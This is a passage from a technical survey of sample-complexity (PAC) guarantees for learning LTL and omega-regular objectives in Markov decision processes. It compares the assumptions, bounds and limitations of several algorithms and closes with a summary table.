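| G ¬w | none | none | w |
| G F c | c | c | none |

For finitary formulas, an existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards provides the guarantee. If S is the set of product states and A the set of actions, the number of samples is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\Big(\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon}\Big)\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

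where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. No transition probability appears, because rare events matter little over a limited time. In 100 steps, a transition with probability 0.0001 per step occurs with probability of about 1%, so a learner that misses it loses at most about 0.01.

Yang and colleagues also tested fifteen combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm, including the sink and two-factor schemes, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. They measured how many samples each needed to produce a policy within 0.1 of the best in 90% of trials. This number rose steeply as p fell. Any algorithm needs at least 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001, according to their bound.

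### Detectable violations are not enough

The safety rule G ¬w fails in the same way as F d, even though a monitor detects every violation as soon as it happens. A bad prefix shows that one run has failed, but to choose a policy, the learner must also know whether future runs will fail. Past runs that stayed dry give little information about a leak the learner has not yet encountered.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety rules. Their version of the guarantee limits how many bad policies an algorithm outputs as it learns forever. Yang and colleagues point out that this theorem shows that at least one safety rule is unlearnable, whereas their own theorem determines whether each formula is learnable.

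Adding a deadline to the charger rule makes its violations detectable but does not make the rule learnable, because no bounded prefix of a run shows that the run will keep meeting the deadline. The designer would also have to limit how long the deadline applies, for example to the first 10,000 steps. The rule is then finitary, but the bound above contains H⁴, which is 10¹⁶ for this horizon.

PAC guarantees are possible for an ordinary constrained MDP when costs are discounted or the horizon is finite, because either condition limits how much distant events matter, and not because violations are visible.

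### Knowing something about the probabilities

A learner can regain a PAC guarantee if it knows enough about the environment beforehand. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) reviews the assumptions behind earlier algorithms. Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm requires knowing which transitions are possible. That knowledge alone would not be enough. If each door led to both rooms, but with the odds reversed between the two environments, the possible transitions would be the same in both, and the learner would still have to wait for a door to open. Yang and colleagues note that Fu and Topcu's guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

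The LTL Constrained Planning algorithm of Voloshin and colleagues relies on a known lower bound β on every non-zero transition probability and on a *generative model*, a simulator that can sample any action in any state. The number of samples for each state-action pair is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac1\beta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon_V^2}\Big(\frac{|S|^2\,\bar V^4}{c_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon_\varphi^4}+\lambda^2\sum_i\frac{|A_i|^2c_{\max}^2}{(1-\bar\Delta_i)^2}\Big)\right).$$

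Here ε_φ and ε_V are the permitted losses in satisfaction probability and cost, and c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest costs per step. The first term is for finding the accepting components, the second for planning a route to them, and the third for finding a low-cost policy inside each component A_i. The third term grows when Δ̄_i is close to 1, which happens if some policies in A_i take a long time to settle into their average behaviour.

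With ten states, c_min = 1, V̄ = 60, ε_φ = 0.01 and ε_V = 1, the second term is about 10¹⁷, even though the proof requires a much larger V̄. The paper's Pacman agent needed only 11 samples per pair, so the formula is useful as proof that a bound exists but not as an estimate of how many samples are needed.

Perez and colleagues' own algorithm maximises the probability of satisfying a single omega-regular rule. They prove that the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the relevant parameters. This guarantee depends on the *ε-recurrence time*, a measure of how quickly a policy converges to satisfying the rule in the limit. Because the algorithm builds a model, it can use Rabin automata, which are unsuitable for model-free learning.

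For reachability, Svoboda and colleagues (2024) assume that the learner knows the *expected conditional distance*, the average number of steps to the goal on runs that reach it. Suppose this distance is at most D for an optimal policy. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction D/H of that policy's successful runs take longer than H steps. Setting H = D/ε and counting only runs that reach the goal within H steps therefore lowers the best probability by at most ε, and the resulting objective is finitary. For D = 50 and ε = 0.05, H is 1,000 steps.

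### A guarantee for an objective and a threshold

Wagner and colleagues give a PAC guarantee for maximising the probability of one recurrence rule while a second holds with probability at least q. Their algorithm needs a generative model, and its guarantee depends on two numbers. B bounds how long a run can take, on average, to settle into its long-run behaviour. The other, p, is a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities of transitions inside maximal end components. The number of samples per state-action pair is

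$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac1p+\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

B covers rare transitions out of a component. If an action leaves the component with probability 0.001, a robot that repeats it stays there for 1,000 steps on average, so B must be at least about 1,000. Rare transitions inside a component need the separate bound p.

Their example of this, adapted to the robot, has a fixed charger that the robot reaches with probability 1/2 and a remote site that a mobile charger visits with probability β at each step. If β = 0, the robot should try for the fixed charger. If β > 0, waiting at the remote site satisfies G F c with probability 1. Every policy settles within two steps, so B is small, but no policy is within 1/8 of the best in both cases. The learner has to find out whether the mobile charger ever comes, which takes a number of samples proportional to 1/β.

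Wagner and colleagues use this idea to prove a lower bound that matches their algorithm up to logarithmic factors. The 1/p term is necessary even without a constraint. By contrast, constrained problems about reaching one set, or reaching it while avoiding another, need only Õ(B/ε²) samples per pair.

The part of the guarantee that concerns p has explicit constants. The probability that the algorithm misidentifies the components because it has missed an internal transition is at most |S|²|A|e^(−Np), where N is the number of samples per state-action pair. With three states, two actions and p = 0.0001, keeping this probability below 5% takes about 59,000 samples per pair. This is about twice the 30,000 needed to see one particular transition with 95% probability, because the 5% limit covers the chance of missing any of the transitions.

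The learned policy may also fall short of the threshold by up to ε, and Wagner and colleagues leave exact compliance for future work. A designer who needs a satisfaction probability of 0.9 could set the threshold to 0.95 and ε to 0.05, provided some policy achieves 0.95. The stricter threshold may reduce the objective value.

### Changing the rule instead

If the designer knows none of these numbers, the remaining way to get a PAC guarantee is to choose a goal that depends less on the distant future. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that every *uniformly continuous* objective is PAC-learnable. An objective assigns a score to every run, and it is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

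The proof gives each H-step history the score of one fixed continuation, so the new objective depends only on the first H steps. This changes no score by more than ε, and an algorithm for finite-horizon rewards can solve the new problem. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, it can compute H, and the whole method becomes an algorithm.

Each run scores 1 if it satisfies the LTL formula and 0 if it does not. For ε below 1, two scores are within ε of each other only if they are equal, so satisfaction is uniformly continuous exactly when the formula is finitary. For other objectives, the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

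Discounted reward machines meet the condition, as does Bozkurt and colleagues' two-factor scheme with fixed discount factors. With their γ = 0.99999, two runs must match for about their first 300,000 steps to guarantee that their scores differ by at most 0.05. The general proof treats every history of that length as a separate state, and with three states and two actions, the number of histories has more than 230,000 digits. Yang and colleagues dropped the usual requirement that the number of samples be polynomial, so their theorem guarantees only that the number is finite.

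Eventual discounting does not meet the condition. Two runs can both stay away from the charger for H steps, after which one charges forever and the other never charges. The first scores 1 and the second scores 0, however large H is. The two-door argument also applies directly, because the run that delivers scores 1 and the other scores 0. Yang and colleagues write that their method also covers Hahn and colleagues' sink scheme, which has the same objective as eventual discounting. This can be true only if the learner also discounts the steps between visits.

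*Discounted LTL* builds the discount into the rule. One version, geometric LTL, gives each temporal operator a time window of random length. If the window closes with probability 0.01 at each step, "eventually deliver" means delivering before it closes, and "always stay dry" means staying dry until it closes. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that geometric LTL is PAC-learnable. Rajeev Alur and co-authors studied model-free learning for discounted LTL the same year.

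In all these cases, the guarantee covers only the new goal. A learner can be within 0.01 of the best geometric LTL score and still choose the risky five-step shortcut over the reliable 50-step corridor. Similarly, a PAC guarantee for the two-factor score does not rule out the shuttling robot, which scores well but is certain to violate G F c.

| Method | Assumption or change | Samples | Constraint beside the objective |
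|---|---|---|---|
| Voloshin and colleagues | Generative model, smallest transition probability β | 1/β plus the planning terms above, per pair | Yes: highest satisfaction probability first, then cost |
| Perez and colleagues | ε-recurrence time | Polynomial in the relevant parameters | No |
| Svoboda and colleagues | Expected conditional distance, for reachability | Finite once the distance is known | No |
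| Wagner and colleagues, reachability | Generative model, transient-time bound B | Õ(B/ε²) per pair | Yes: a probability threshold |
| Wagner and colleagues, recurrence | Generative model, B and internal probability bound p | Õ(1/p + B/ε²) per pair | Yes: a probability threshold |
| Geometric LTL | Operators with random time windows | Finite, whatever the transition probabilities | No |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | A computable or uniformly continuous objective | Finite, whatever the transition probabilities | No |

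### Learning without any known bounds

A learner that knows neither B nor p can still converge in the limit. Wagner and colleagues run their recurrence algorithm repeatedly on a growing set of samples. With N samples per pair, they set the assumed transient-time bound to N^(1/4) and the tolerance to N^(−1/4). The assumed bound eventually exceeds the true one, and after that only finitely many runs fail, as with Palasamudram and colleagues' staged algorithm. So with probability 1, both the threshold violation and the loss in the objective tend to zero.

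If an environment's true transient-time bound is 100, the assumed bound becomes valid only at N = 100⁴, or 100 million samples per pair, and the learner gets no signal when this happens. The 2025 version of the work also proves that planning on an estimated model, which improves as samples accumulate, converges for general omega-regular objectives and constraints, but it gives no convergence rate.
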